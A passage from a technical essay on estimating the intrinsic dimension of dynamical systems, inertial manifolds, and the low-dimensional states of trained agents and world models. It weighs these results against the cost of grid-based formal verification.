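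This was a small and rather harsh test, but milder ones give similar results. Binnie and colleagues placed 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 5.85 without noise, 8.58 at the lowest of three noise levels, and 10.42 at the highest. The correlation dimension, which they found the most resistant to this kind of noise, rose from 5.82 without noise to 7.48 at the lowest level and about 9 at the highest.

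One remedy is to use more distant neighbours, or thin out the sample, until the estimate stays steady over a range of scales, but larger neighbourhoods are less flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise-curvature dilemma, because noise dominates small neighbourhoods and curvature takes over as they grow. When they varied the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100 without noise, the estimates hardly changed, because the neighbourhoods scaled with the sphere. As they added noise, the estimates worsened faster on smaller, more sharply curved spheres. If the noise is as large as the bends in the surface, there may be no scale at which any method gives the right answer.

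### Curvature, uneven data and small samples

Curvature can also distort the estimate when the sample is small, even without noise. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested a three-dimensional surface that bends through all six of its coordinates. With 500 points, local PCA gave an estimate of 5.83 dimensions, because each neighbourhood was large enough to include bends in nearly every direction.

Uneven density causes a similar problem where data are sparse, because the nearest neighbours are far away and the set can bend more between them. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled their test sets unevenly, the errors generally grew, especially in high dimensions, but they shrank on the strongly bent surfaces. They suspect this happened because the points had bunched together in a few regions and missed the most curved parts.

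Estimators usually underestimate the dimension when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of increasing dimension, and found that TwoNN's underestimate grew with the dimension. One reason is that points near the edge of a ball have no neighbours on one side, and in high dimensions most points are near the edge. In a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius. Spheres have no edge, but in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, TwoNN's average estimate for 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere was still only 15.9. At ten bins per axis, that error would make the predicted number of cells more than 10,000 times too small.

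A standard correction for underestimation doesn't work, because estimators overestimate the dimension of some sets. The rotations of four-dimensional space form a set of dimension 6, but Binnie and colleagues found that several estimators gave 7 or more, even without noise. They conclude that no estimator is satisfactory on curved sets with more than six dimensions. This seriously limits what can be estimated for systems like the twelve-variable robot arm.

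The two surveys also recommend different methods. Binnie and colleagues favour one based on the angles between neighbours, while Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux favour TwoNN and a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature. On real data, those last two can disagree wildly, as Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's own results show:

| Data | Coordinates | Accepted dimension | TwoNN | Local PCA | Curvature-adjusted PCA |
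|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 images of a sculpted face | 4,096 | 3 | 3.49 | 10.05 | 25.71 |
| 6,742 images of a handwritten 1 | 784 | 8 to 11 | 12.98 | 15.41 | 84.66 |
| 6,240 recordings of spoken letters | 616 | 16 to 22 | 9.11 | 34.44 | 54.22 |

Only the faces have a dimension known independently of any estimator, because the images were made by varying two camera angles and the lighting. The accepted ranges for the other two datasets come from earlier estimates, so they can't really show which method is right. Both surveys advise trying several estimators and a range of settings. That is sensible, but for the spoken letters a verifier would still have to choose between 10^9 and 10^54 cells.

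### The climate attractor

Climate scientists argued over these problems in the 1980s. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) tried to determine key properties of the climate from a single time series, the isotope record of deep-sea cores, which covers about the past million years. Such a record has only one number for each time, so researchers build each multidimensional point from several readings taken at regular intervals. They then compute the correlation dimension, adding readings to each point until the estimate stops rising. Nicolis and Nicolis reported an attractor of dimension near 3, which suggested that a few variables might govern the ice ages.

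Grassberger, who co-invented the method, disagreed. In *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986) he reported no sign of such an attractor in either the global climate of the past one to two million years or a local record of 7,000 yearly averages. The global record had only 200 to 400 data points, because each was an average over 5,000 years.

In *Dimension of weather and climate attractors* (1991), Edward Lorenz argued that even a sound calculation can give a low dimension that doesn't apply to the whole of a large system, if the measured variable is only weakly linked to the rest. For example, a thermometer in a refrigerator mostly records the compressor switching on and off, so its readings would suggest a dimension of about 1, whatever was happening in the rest of the house.

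Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out in 1992 how high a dimension a record of a given length can reveal. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If D is the largest distance between any two points, the fraction of pairs closer than ε is about (ε/D)^d. To measure a slope at all, there must be at least one pair that close, which gives the limit that Binnie and colleagues quote:

d < 2 log N / log(D/ε).

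If the plot has to cover at least a tenfold range of distances, the limit is twice the base-10 logarithm of N. For 200 to 400 values, that is about 5. The estimate of 3 is below this limit, so the limit doesn't prove it wrong. But even a climate with fifty dimensions couldn't have given an estimate much above 5 from such a short record, so the low estimate is weak evidence of a simple climate. By the same formula, finding a dimension of 20 would take 10^10 points. Binnie and colleagues object that the derivation assumes the same power law holds up to the largest distance, which is generally false. The limit is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

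### Dimension and location

A verifier needs more than the correct dimension to decide where to put the cells. The cart's centre line has dimension 1, but so does a parallel line 1.8 metres to the side, which runs into the pillar. Shifting, rotating or smoothly bending a set leaves its dimension unchanged. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe dimension estimation as one part of manifold learning, the larger problem of recovering the set itself. Manifold learning algorithms often need the user to supply the dimension in advance.

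Finding the set also takes far more data than estimating its dimension. A few thousand points may be enough to estimate a dimension of 8 if the set is smooth and the noise is low. But at ten bins per axis, such a set has about 10^8 cells. Even if all of them were equally likely, it would take almost two billion independent draws to see every cell at least once.

An estimate can also be accurate even when some states lie far from the set. In another test on the six-dimensional sphere, Binnie and colleagues moved 250 of the 2,500 points out to between three and six times the sphere's radius. TwoNN's average estimate barely changed, from 5.88 to 5.91. A verifier who relied on this estimate and covered only the sphere with cells would leave out a tenth of the states already in the data.

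## How many dimensions do physical systems use?

A system can use few dimensions because its measurements are redundant. Each frame of the pendulum film has 49,152 numbers, but all of them depend on a single angle. Removing that redundancy only gets a verifier down to the number of variables an engineer would have written down anyway. Damping, such as friction or viscosity, can reduce the dimension further, below the number of state variables.

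### How damping removes dimensions

When the ends of a metal rod stay at zero degrees, any temperature profile along it is a sum of sine waves, called modes, so the rod's state is an infinite list of amplitudes. In suitable units, the amplitude of the nth mode shrinks as e^(−n²t). By time 1, the first mode has fallen to 37% of its starting value, the second to 2%, and the fifth to about one part in 70 billion, so the first mode's amplitude alone describes the profile closely.

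The rod eventually cools to zero everywhere, but many damped systems also receive energy and never come to rest. Zelik (2022), in *Attractors. Then and now*, describes the usual physical picture of such systems. Energy enters mainly through the long waves, nonlinear effects pass it to shorter ones, and damping removes it, most strongly from the shortest. Only finitely many long waves can gain energy, and they eventually determine the short ones. Zelik warns that this picture is far from rigorous, because modes are only well defined for equations that are close to linear. Mathematicians therefore work with two other objects.

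A global attractor is a compact set that the dynamics map onto itself and that draws in every bounded set of starting states. Theorems show that for many damped equations in a bounded region, the attractor has finite dimension even though the state space is infinite-dimensional. These theorems use the box-counting dimension, which the case against state explosion also relies on. It is the exponent at which the number of balls needed to cover the attractor grows as the balls shrink.

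An inertial manifold is a smooth surface of finite dimension that contains the attractor. A trajectory that starts on the surface stays there, and every other trajectory converges exponentially fast to a trajectory on the surface. On the surface, the long waves determine the short ones, so a finite system of ordinary differential equations describes the long-term behaviour.

An inertial manifold is much more useful to a verifier than an attractor alone. According to Zelik, there is generally no way to control how slowly a system approaches its attractor, so nobody can be sure that it has come close. States approach an inertial manifold exponentially, so after a given time they lie within a bounded distance of it.

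It also provides better coordinates than projection onto a flat space. Almost any projection of a d-dimensional attractor onto a flat space of more than 2d dimensions keeps its points distinct, but points very close together in the projection may be much further apart on the attractor. For example, if the original distance can be as large as the square root of the projected one, a projected cell 0.0001 wide could contain states 0.01 apart. The equations in the projected coordinates may not even determine a unique future.

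### Which equations have an inertial manifold?

Almost all proofs that inertial manifolds exist rely on a spectral gap (*Inertial Manifold Neural Operator for Dissipative Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations*, 2026). A spectral gap is a large jump between the decay rates of successive modes. In the standard theorem, which Zelik (2013) proves in *Inertial manifolds and finite-dimensional reduction for dissipative PDEs*, the jump must be more than twice the largest factor by which the nonlinear term can magnify the difference between two states. The modes above the gap then decay too fast to behave independently of those below it.

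The rod's decay rates are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and keep growing. They eventually exceed what any given nonlinear term with a finite magnification factor requires. An inertial manifold therefore exists for a broad class of one-dimensional reaction-diffusion equations, which describe chemicals that spread and react along a line.

More space dimensions make large gaps harder to find. On a square whose opposite edges join up, the decay rates are the sums of two square numbers. The gaps between these sums can be arbitrarily large, so the proof still works. On a cube whose opposite faces join up, the rates are sums of three squares, and no gap is longer than 3. Mallet-Paret and Sell had to find a different proof for the cube. Zelik's examples also include the Cahn-Hilliard equation for separating mixtures, on a sphere or on the joined-up square, and the Swift-Hohenberg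 equation for pattern formation in three dimensions.

For the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of liquids and gases, the question is open even in two dimensions. Vu and Nguyen (2026) call it a major open problem in *Periodicity and Inertial Manifolds for Navier-Stokes Flows on d-Spheres*, and prove a special case for flows on spheres of more than two dimensions. Their result requires a weak, periodic force and a spectral gap, and applies to a modified equation that matches the real one only near a particular periodic flow. Forced two-dimensional flows do have a global attractor, and *Characterizing the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor in two-dimensional turbulence* (2025) cites upper and lower bounds on its dimension.

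A system can have a finite-dimensional attractor but no inertial manifold. Zelik describes an example with eight equations on a ring, for substances that react, diffuse and drift. Two of its trajectories approach each other faster than any exponential, which smooth equations in finitely many variables don't allow. Systems of the same form do have an inertial manifold on an interval if the values at both ends stay at zero.

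### The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation

The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation has a proven inertial manifold, and researchers have measured its dimension in several ways. It describes flame fronts and thin films of liquid flowing down a slope, among other things. For a quantity u on a ring of length L, it reads

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ν ∂⁴u/∂x⁴.

The first term on the right moves energy between waves without changing the total. The second supplies energy, and the third removes it with a strength set by the viscosity ν. Edson, Bunder and colleagues simulated the equation with ν = 1 in *Lyapunov exponents of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE* (2019). The solution settled into a travelling wave on a ring of length 12, formed chaotic cells at length 36, and was turbulent at length 100.

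A wave's wavenumber k is 2π divided by its wavelength. Without the nonlinear term, a wave would grow at the rate k² − νk⁴, so waves with k below 1/√ν gain energy and shorter ones lose it. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni (2026), in *A model for the dimension of the inertial manifold*, add up these rates from zero to a cutoff k_d, chosen so that the gains and losses cancel:

∫₀^(k_d) (k² − νk⁴) dk = 0.

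This gives k_d³/3 = νk_d⁵/5, so k_d = √(5/(3ν)). A wave must fit round the ring a whole number of times, which leaves about L·k_d/2π waves up to the cutoff. Each wave needs two numbers, such as its height and its position, so the estimated dimension is

d = (L/π)·√(5/(3ν)).

For L = 22 and ν = 1, this is 7.00 × 1.29, or about 9.

Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni stress that the argument is heuristic and doesn't bound the dimension of the inertial manifold. The argument assumes that the system needs exactly enough waves for the gains and losses to cancel. The integral also gives every wave the same weight, although some carry far more energy than others. But their simulations support the cutoff. The dissipation began to fall steeply close to k_d over a wide range of ring lengths and viscosities.

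They then counted dimensions in two other ways. First, they trained autoencoders with bottlenecks of different sizes on about 100,000 snapshots. Second, they used Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small deviations from a trajectory grow or shrink in different directions. The exponents, sorted from largest to smallest, stay near zero for a while and then drop steeply. The dimension count is the number of exponents before the drop.

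| Ring length L | Viscosity ν | Formula | Autoencoder | Lyapunov count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 9 | 8 ± 1 | 8.0 ± 0.3 |
| 44 | 1 | 18 | 19 ± 1 | 18.5 ± 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 41 | 42 ± 5 | 41 ± 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 82 | 90 ± 5 | 83 ± 1 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 260 | 260 ± 10 | 264 ± 7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 411 | 410 ± 10 | 411 ± 5 |

Other groups found similar dimensions for ν = 1. Linot and Graham (2020), in *Deep learning to discover and predict dynamics on an inertial manifold*, needed seven numbers for the shape of the wave at L = 22 and one more for its position on the ring. Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, found 8, 18 and 28 dimensions at lengths 22, 44 and 66. A nearest-neighbour estimator gave only 4 and 7 for the first two lengths, another example of how far off such estimates can be.

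Eight numbers also seem to be enough to predict the system at L = 22, though being able to reconstruct a snapshot from them doesn't guarantee this. Zeng and colleagues trained a network to forecast in their eight coordinates, and an example forecast followed the true solution for nearly 50 time units. Small errors in this system grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 time units.

The Lyapunov count comes from Yang, Takeuchi and colleagues (2008), in *Hyperbolicity and the effective dimension of spatially-extended dissipative systems*. They found that small deviations in the counted directions can spread among those directions and grow, while deviations in any other direction die away without affecting the rest. This suggests that small disturbances in the uncounted directions would only thicken the tube around the manifold. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the count equals the manifold's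 dimension. The proven upper bound they cite for that dimension grows much faster, as L^2.46. Takeuchi, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Hyperbolic decoupling of tangent space and effective dimension of dissipative systems*, found the same split in equations with two space dimensions, but the link to the inertial manifold remained a conjecture.

The attractor probably has a lower dimension than the manifold around it. A common estimate, the Kaplan-Yorke dimension, is roughly the number of Lyapunov exponents one can add up, starting with the largest, before the total turns negative. Edson and colleagues obtained 5.2 at L = 22 and 22.4 at L = 100, not much more than half of the Lyapunov counts. With ten bins per axis at L = 100, the attractor would take roughly 10^22 cells and the manifold roughly 10^41. Covering only the attractor could be enough for an undisturbed system that has already settled.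 But a disturbance can push the state off the attractor while leaving it on the manifold, and a sound proof has to cover those states too.

### Dimension grows with the size of the system

The cutoff k_d depends on the viscosity but not on the length of the ring, so a longer ring has more waves below the cutoff. With ν = 1, the formula gives about 0.41 dimensions per unit of length, so every 2.4 units of extra length add a dimension. With ten bins per axis, each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten. Going from L = 22 to L = 44 raises the dimension from 8 to 18. At a billion cells a second, the time needed to go through every cell rises from a tenth of a second to about 30 years.

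A low dimension still greatly reduces the computation needed. Zeng and colleagues recorded the ring of length 22 at 64 points, so a grid over those values would have 10^64 cells instead of 10^8. But a ring ten times as long would need 640 points at the same spacing, and the formula gives it about 90 dimensions. Both exponents grow in proportion to the length, so the number of cells still grows exponentially, though from a much lower starting point.

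The same thing happens when a system consists of separate parts. If one part needs N₁ cells and another needs N₂, any cell of the first can occur with any cell of the second, so the pair needs N₁ × N₂ cells, while their dimensions only add. For example, if ten carts drive in ten separate corridors, each with its own wind, each cart's reachable set is the two-dimensional band of 500 cells. Together the carts have 20 dimensions and 500^10, or about 10^27, cells.

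These carts don't affect one another, so a verifier can check them separately, using only 5,000 cells in total. This doesn't work if the carts share a corridor and slow down for each other, because each cart's next move then depends on where the others are.

*Microextensive Chaos of a Spatially Extended System* reports that the dimension of a Kuramoto-Sivashinsky ring's attractor grows linearly with the ring's length, but concludes that the length per dimension isn't the size of any actual subsystem. That is a reason to be cautious about treating a long ring as a chain of independent short ones. A verifier that cut the ring into sections would also have to treat whatever crosses each cut as a disturbance.

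### Undamped waves

In *Learning a Reduced Basis of Dynamical Systems using an Autoencoder*, Sondak and Protopapas (2020) trained autoencoders with and without a penalty for using latent numbers. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation at L = 22, the best network used 10 of its 32 latent numbers. The Korteweg-de Vries equation has no damping term and describes waves that can travel without losing energy. On this equation, the best network had no penalty, and even its least active latent number varied more than 60% as much as the most active one. When they added damping to the equation, the number of active dimensions fell almost steadily as the damping increased.

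The network's failure to compress the undamped data doesn't show how many dimensions the equation uses, because all the data came from one starting state and a single run traces only a curve. The theoretical argument is stronger. Without damping, differences between starting states persist, so a verifier has to cover just as many dimensions however long the system runs.

### Variables recovered from video

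A frictionless pendulum doesn't lose dimensions either. Chen and colleagues recovered the same number of variables from their films of single and double pendulums as a textbook would use, though not necessarily the same variables. Compressing the film therefore doesn't help a verifier that already has the pendulum's equations. It is useful for a system whose only input is a camera, when nobody has written down the state variables.

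Damping does contribute in the chemical pattern that Zeng and colleagues studied, a rotating spiral recorded as 20,402 numbers per snapshot. Their autoencoder reduced each snapshot to two numbers. The system settles into a cycle that repeats exactly, so its states form a closed loop. As with the cart's centre line, the loop has dimension 1 but needs two latent numbers.

### Turbulent flow and larger scenes

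Couette flow is the flow of fluid between two parallel walls that slide past each other. In *Dynamics of a data-driven low-dimensional model of turbulent minimal Couette flow* (2023), Linot and Graham simulated a turbulent case that takes about 100,000 variables to resolve fully. Their learned models used fewer than 20 and still reproduced key features of the flow, including the cycle in which long streaks break down and form again. *Turbulence control in plane Couette flow using low-dimensional neural ODE-based models* (2023) used 25 coordinates for a version with control inputs.

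These reductions are impressive, but the number of variables in a good model isn't necessarily the dimension of the set of states. Zeng and colleagues point out that a model can predict many aspects of a system, especially its statistics, with far fewer dimensions than the true manifold has. Such a model may be good enough to forecast drag, but a safety proof also has to account for whatever the model leaves out.

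The simulated flow was also in a box about as small as turbulence can survive in. If dimension grows with volume as it does with length in the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a larger channel would need many more variables. It is hard to estimate how many, because counting waves doesn't work well for fluids. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni note that this method overestimates the dimensions that autoencoders find for convection and for Kolmogorov flow, a standard test case for turbulence.

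None of these studies measures the dimension of traffic, a team of robots or a weather model, but adding up the dimensions of separate vehicles gives a rough estimate for traffic. The simple vehicle that Peper and colleagues tried to verify has three state variables, so ten such vehicles moving freely use 30 dimensions. If each vehicle kept perfectly to its lane, its distance along the lane would be enough to describe it, and the total would fall to 10. A computer that processes a billion cells a second could cover those 10 dimensions in about ten seconds, but a hundred vehicles would need 100 dimensions even with perfect lane-keeping.

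## How many dimensions do trained agents and networks use?

A vehicle that keeps perfectly to its lane uses one dimension, while one that moves freely uses three. The difference comes from the steering, not the vehicle's physics. If training similarly confines agents to a small part of the state space, a verifier might need cells only for that part.

### The 2d_a + 1 theorem

*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the states that trained policies reach within a short time concentrate near a manifold of dimension at most 2d_a + 1, however many state variables the system has. Here d_a is the number of action dimensions, such as the number of motors on a robot, and a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from the current state.

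The theorem covers systems of the form

ds/dt = g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + h₂(s)a₂ + …,

with one term for each action dimension. The drift g is how the state would move if every action were zero, and h_i is the direction in which action i pushes it.

Over a very short time, the drift carries the state along a single curve and the actions push it off that curve in up to d_a directions, giving d_a + 1 dimensions. Over a slightly longer time, the pushes change because each h_i depends on the state, which has moved. Each action can alter its own effect and that of every other action, which could add d_a² more directions. In a very wide network, however, the products of actions that determine these changes cluster around their averages. The changes then combine into one vector per push, adding only d_a directions. With six motors, the count falls from 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 to 1 + 6 + 6 = 13.

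The set in the theorem comes from many possible training runs. A single deterministic policy started from a single state traces a curve, so its states have dimension 1 regardless of the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a deterministic, smooth environment, which excludes random disturbances. All trajectories start from one fixed state and last only a short time δ. Part of the state's motion, of order δ³, stays outside the theorem's manifold. The result is therefore local and does not bound the dimension of all the states an agent visits in a long run.

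The policy must be a network with one hidden layer, whose width tends to infinity. Tiwari and colleagues approximate it with a function that is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the state. Training starts from random weights and changes only the hidden layer. The training steps shrink towards zero as the network widens, and their random errors must stay within certain bounds. An oracle supplies the exact gradient of the value function, which real training has to estimate.

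Even then, the attained states only concentrate near the manifold. The probability of finding a state falls exponentially with its distance from the manifold, but a sound proof must also cover improbable states. The paper also gives slightly different dimensions in different places, with 2d_a + 2 in its proof sketch once the elapsed time varies and 2d_a + 3 in an informal extension to all of training.

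### Estimates in simulated robots

Tiwari and colleagues checked the bound on four robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard method, using networks with one hidden layer to stay close to the theory. They pooled states from several training runs and estimated the dimension with TwoNN. In all four tasks, the estimate was below 2d_a + 1 and far below the number of state coordinates.

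These results support the idea that trained agents stay within a few dimensions, but they don't test the theorem very closely. The recorded trajectories were whole runs, but the theorem covers short times. In a separate test, the linear approximation matched an ordinary network's performance only above about 33,000 hidden units, but the networks that controlled the robots had 400. TwoNN also tends to underestimate high dimensions, which makes an upper bound easier to satisfy.

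For Cheetah, a simulated runner with six powered joints, the bound is 13, and the simulator's usual observation has 17 numbers. With ten bins per axis, going through every cell at a billion per second would take about three hours for 13 dimensions and about three years for 17.

The dimension may be lower still. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported estimates close to d_a + 1, which is 7 for Cheetah. Tiwari et al. also trained policies that compressed the state through a layer of only d_a + 1 units. These policies did at least as well as ordinary ones on three of four tasks. They did worse on Reacher, a simulated arm, perhaps because the method also required the compressed states to preserve distances.

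### A chain that inputs can steer anywhere

The most informative experiment for a verifier uses a much simpler system, a chain of variables in which each one is the rate of change of the one before:

ds₁/dt = s₂, ds₂/dt = s₃, …, ds_n/dt = u.

The single input u acts only on the last variable. With three variables, we can think of the chain as a cart's position, velocity and acceleration, where u is the rate at which the acceleration changes.

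An input that can vary freely over time can steer this chain to any state. If the cart starts at rest and u is 1 for one second, −1 for two seconds and 1 for another second, the acceleration rises to 1, falls to −1 and returns to zero. The velocity rises to 1 and returns to zero, and the cart comes to rest 2 metres from where it began. Other timings give other combinations of position, velocity and acceleration. In control theory, a system ds/dt = As + Bu can be steered to any state exactly when the vectors B, AB, A²B and so on span the whole state space. For the chain, these vectors are the n coordinate directions in reverse order, so they span it.

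Tiwari and colleagues then considered only feedback policies, which choose the input u from the current state. They drew 1,000 policies at random from their linearised family and ran each for 5 time units in steps of 0.01, which gave 500,000 states. As they increased the number of state variables from 3 to 10, the estimated dimension of the states reached stayed below 3, the theorem's bound for one input.

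A constant input u helps to explain this. Applied from rest for time t, it takes the three-variable cart to position ut³/6, velocity ut²/2 and acceleration ut. These states depend on only two numbers, u and t, so they form a surface. A smooth policy's output changes little over a short time, so the states it reaches in that time stay close to such a surface. The manoeuvre that brought the cart to rest left the surface by reversing the input twice at the right moments.

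The policies in this experiment were random, so the low dimension comes from the kind of policy, not from training. The physics still allows motion in every direction, and a different policy or a disturbance can produce it. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.01 adds to the input of a ten-variable chain, and no controller resists it. Held at 0.01 for one second, the disturbance moves the last variable by 0.01 but the first by only 0.01/10!, or about three billionths. After ten seconds, it has moved the first variable by about 28. A disturbance that varies over time can also move the ten variables independently, so the reachable set has all ten dimensions. The set is extremely thin in some of them after one second, but it widens over time until it is no longer thin in any.

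A good controller would keep these deviations small, but the system could still move in those directions. A verifier can use a policy's low dimension only if the proof covers that exact policy and bounds how far any allowed disturbance can push the system away from the low-dimensional set. Retraining the agent would invalidate the proof, because the new policy might reach other states.

The 2023 version made the much stronger claim that the states reached under all smooth policies form a manifold of dimension at most d_a + 1, which would be 2 for the chain. But for every smooth path the chain allows that doesn't cross itself, some smooth policy follows it, so the smooth policies together can reach a three-dimensional set even with three variables. The chain shows why the later theorem had to restrict the policies, though it isn't strictly a counterexample, because it violates one of the 2023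 theorem's assumptions whenever it is at rest with zero input.

### Inside the network

A network can also have a low-dimensional state of its own. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, so they are dynamical systems. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained one to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. They searched for states in which the network's activity barely changed, and found eight stable ones, one for each combination of the three memories. Nearby unstable states governed the switches between them. These few states were enough to explain how a large network worked. However, a network that remembers k signs this way needs 2^k stable states, or about a million for twenty signs. That number grows as fast as the number of states in an n-bit counter, even if the dynamics around each stable state are low-dimensional.

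A verifier can also face exponentially many cases in a network without feedback. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero (inactive) or passes its input on unchanged (active). Each pattern of active and inactive units gives a region of inputs where the network is a linear function. A network with 26 units has 2^26, or about 67 million, conceivable patterns.

A network has far fewer linear regions on low-dimensional data. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris (2022) trained a network of 26 units on points from a circle and counted the linear regions that the circle crossed. The number stayed close to 26 throughout training and hardly changed when they placed the circle in a space with more dimensions. They also prove an upper bound, for data on a manifold of dimension m, on the average number of points per unit of volume where m region boundaries meet. The bound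 is the number of ways to choose m of the network's units, multiplied by a constant to the power m. For 26 units, the number of choices is 26 when m is 1 and about 1.6 million when m is 8. The bound therefore depends much more on m than on the number of inputs, but it still rises quickly as m grows.

In a second experiment, Tiwari and Konidaris used a network that generates painted faces to trace a curve from one face to another, with a realistic face at every step. A straight line between the same two images passes through pictures that aren't faces. A classifier they had trained on such paintings had fewer linear regions per unit length along the curve than along the line. A verifier that follows the data would therefore have fewer cases to check, but we can't infer from this how the classifier behaves elsewhere.

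### World models in simple environments

World models are the most direct way to test the claim that a network learns a system's low-dimensional set. Part of this claim holds without measurement for the simplest ones, which encode one picture at a time. Their encoder is a smooth function, so it can't raise the dimension of the set of pictures, just as it can't turn a surface into a solid.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, a world model that encodes each picture as 192 numbers and uses the agent's action to predict the next 192. In one of its tasks, TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. The dot's two coordinates determine the whole picture, so the set of encoded pictures has dimension at most 2.

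A low-dimensional set of latent states can still be folded up inside the larger latent space. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared straight-line distances between LeWM's latent states with the dot's real distance from its goal. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of one goal but −0.17 over all positions, so states that were closer to the goal in latent space tended slightly to be farther from it in reality. Mapping methods that rely only on near neighbours unfolded the latent states into a recognisable plan of the two rooms, but methods that preserve straight-line distances folded the rooms onto each other.

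You and colleagues then joined neighbouring latent states into a graph and measured distance along its edges. Using this distance, without retraining, raised the agent's success rate on the most distant TwoRoom goals from 27% to 95%. This is good evidence that the latent states lie near a curved set of low dimension. The curvature also matters for choosing cell size, because a cell wider than the gap between two folds could contain positions in different parts of the rooms, and the abstraction would then let the dot jump between them.

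Other world models also compress simple environments well. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) used 64 latent numbers to represent a dot with two coordinates, but two principal components carried almost all the variance. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to put the most useful information in its first latent numbers. On a system with four known state variables, the first four of the model's eight latent numbers held most of the information that a linear readout could recover. However, this method is not guaranteed to find the true number of variables.

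Plots of principal components can also make the dimension look too low. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) plots the latent states for three tasks on three principal components, where they seem to form roughly two-dimensional surfaces, but cautions that such plots don't establish the intrinsic dimension. In one of the tasks, PushT, the goal is to push a T-shaped block across a table. It takes three numbers to locate the block and two to locate the pusher, so a two-dimensional latent set would have lost some of the state. More probably, the latent states also vary in other directions, but by less, and the plots don't show those directions.

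Making the latent state too small is risky for the same reason. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) tested encoders on data with eight underlying factors. Encoders with fewer than eight outputs recovered as many factors as they had outputs and mostly lost the rest. A verifier using such an encoder could describe most of the system precisely but have almost no information about the one variable that leads to a crash.

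### Predicted states

The argument that an encoder can't raise the dimension doesn't apply to a world model's predictions. In TwoRoom, predictions made from one picture and ten actions of two numbers each can depend on 2 + 20 = 22 numbers. In the real rooms, every sequence of actions ends at some position, so the final states still have only two dimensions. But a predictor with even small errors may predict slightly different latent states for action sequences that end at the same position. The set of predicted states can then be thicker than the set of encoded states, and a verifier that runs the model forward has to cover the predicted set.

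A world model's predictions may also be wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a world model as faithful if it gives different environment states different latent states, and if its predicted latent states match the encodings of the states the environment actually reaches. The paper tests DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, whose latent states contain 1,536, 512 and 192 numbers, on simulated systems with three to six state variables. None was faithful. When the models learned from images of a pole balanced on a cart, their predictions departed from the true motion within 0.6 seconds.

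Velocity was often harder to recover from the latent states than position. The researchers trained separate networks to read physical quantities from these states, and compared the errors with those of a readout trained on shuffled data. In most cases, errors in position were at most 7% of that baseline, while errors in velocity ranged from 3% to 22%. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards with very poor predictions. An agent's success therefore doesn't show that its world model is accurate enough for a proof, even if its latent states have the right dimension.

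Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of the intrinsic dimension of the encoded or predicted latent states in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or LeWM. There also seems to be no such estimate for a world model trained on real driving or robot video, where the argument about state explosion would matter most.

The closest figure comes from a network that encodes ordinary images. *Twins* (2026) applied TwoNN to the features of SigLIP, which describes each image with 768 numbers, and found an intrinsic dimension of about 15. Even with only 15 dimensions, ten bins per axis would give 10^15 cells. Enumerating them at a billion a second would take about twelve days, and halving the bin width would raise this to about a thousand years.

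Even a direct estimate for a world model might be inconclusive, because estimates can vary widely with the method. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (2026) studied the weights of networks trained on versions of the chaotic Lorenz system that differed in one parameter. The estimated dimension of the weights was 19.9 with TwoNN and 12.3 with an estimator that used 20 neighbours. For embeddings of the same weights, estimates ranged from 1.4 to 11.4, depending on the method and the scale.

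### Pieces of different dimension

A single estimate may also hide differences in dimension between parts of the set. For example, if we ignore rotations, locating a robot gripper and a cube on a table takes five numbers while the gripper is in the air, three for the gripper and two for the cube. Once the gripper holds the cube, three numbers are enough if it always grasps the cube the same way. The states then form a union of two manifolds, one with five dimensions and one with three.

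Yaodong Yu and colleagues assumed a union of this kind in 2023 when they designed a network layer that gives data on different manifolds separate representations. Tiwari and colleagues replaced one ordinary layer in their agents' networks with this layer, which improved performance on four simulated walking and standing tasks. The standard network had failed to learn two of those tasks, both with a dog-like robot. This is only indirect evidence for a union of manifolds, because the layer might help for other reasons.

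If the picture is right, average dimension is a poor guide to cost. Suppose 99% of the recorded states lie on a three-dimensional piece and 1% on an eight-dimensional one, well apart from each other. TwoNN averages the logarithms of its distance ratios, so in a large sample it would give

1 / (0.99/3 + 0.01/8) ≈ 3.02.

At ten bins per axis, the common piece requires 1,000 cells and the rare one requires 100 million. A verifier that allocated cells for three dimensions would have about a hundred-thousandth of the cells required, even though the rare states were in the data.

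### Token embeddings

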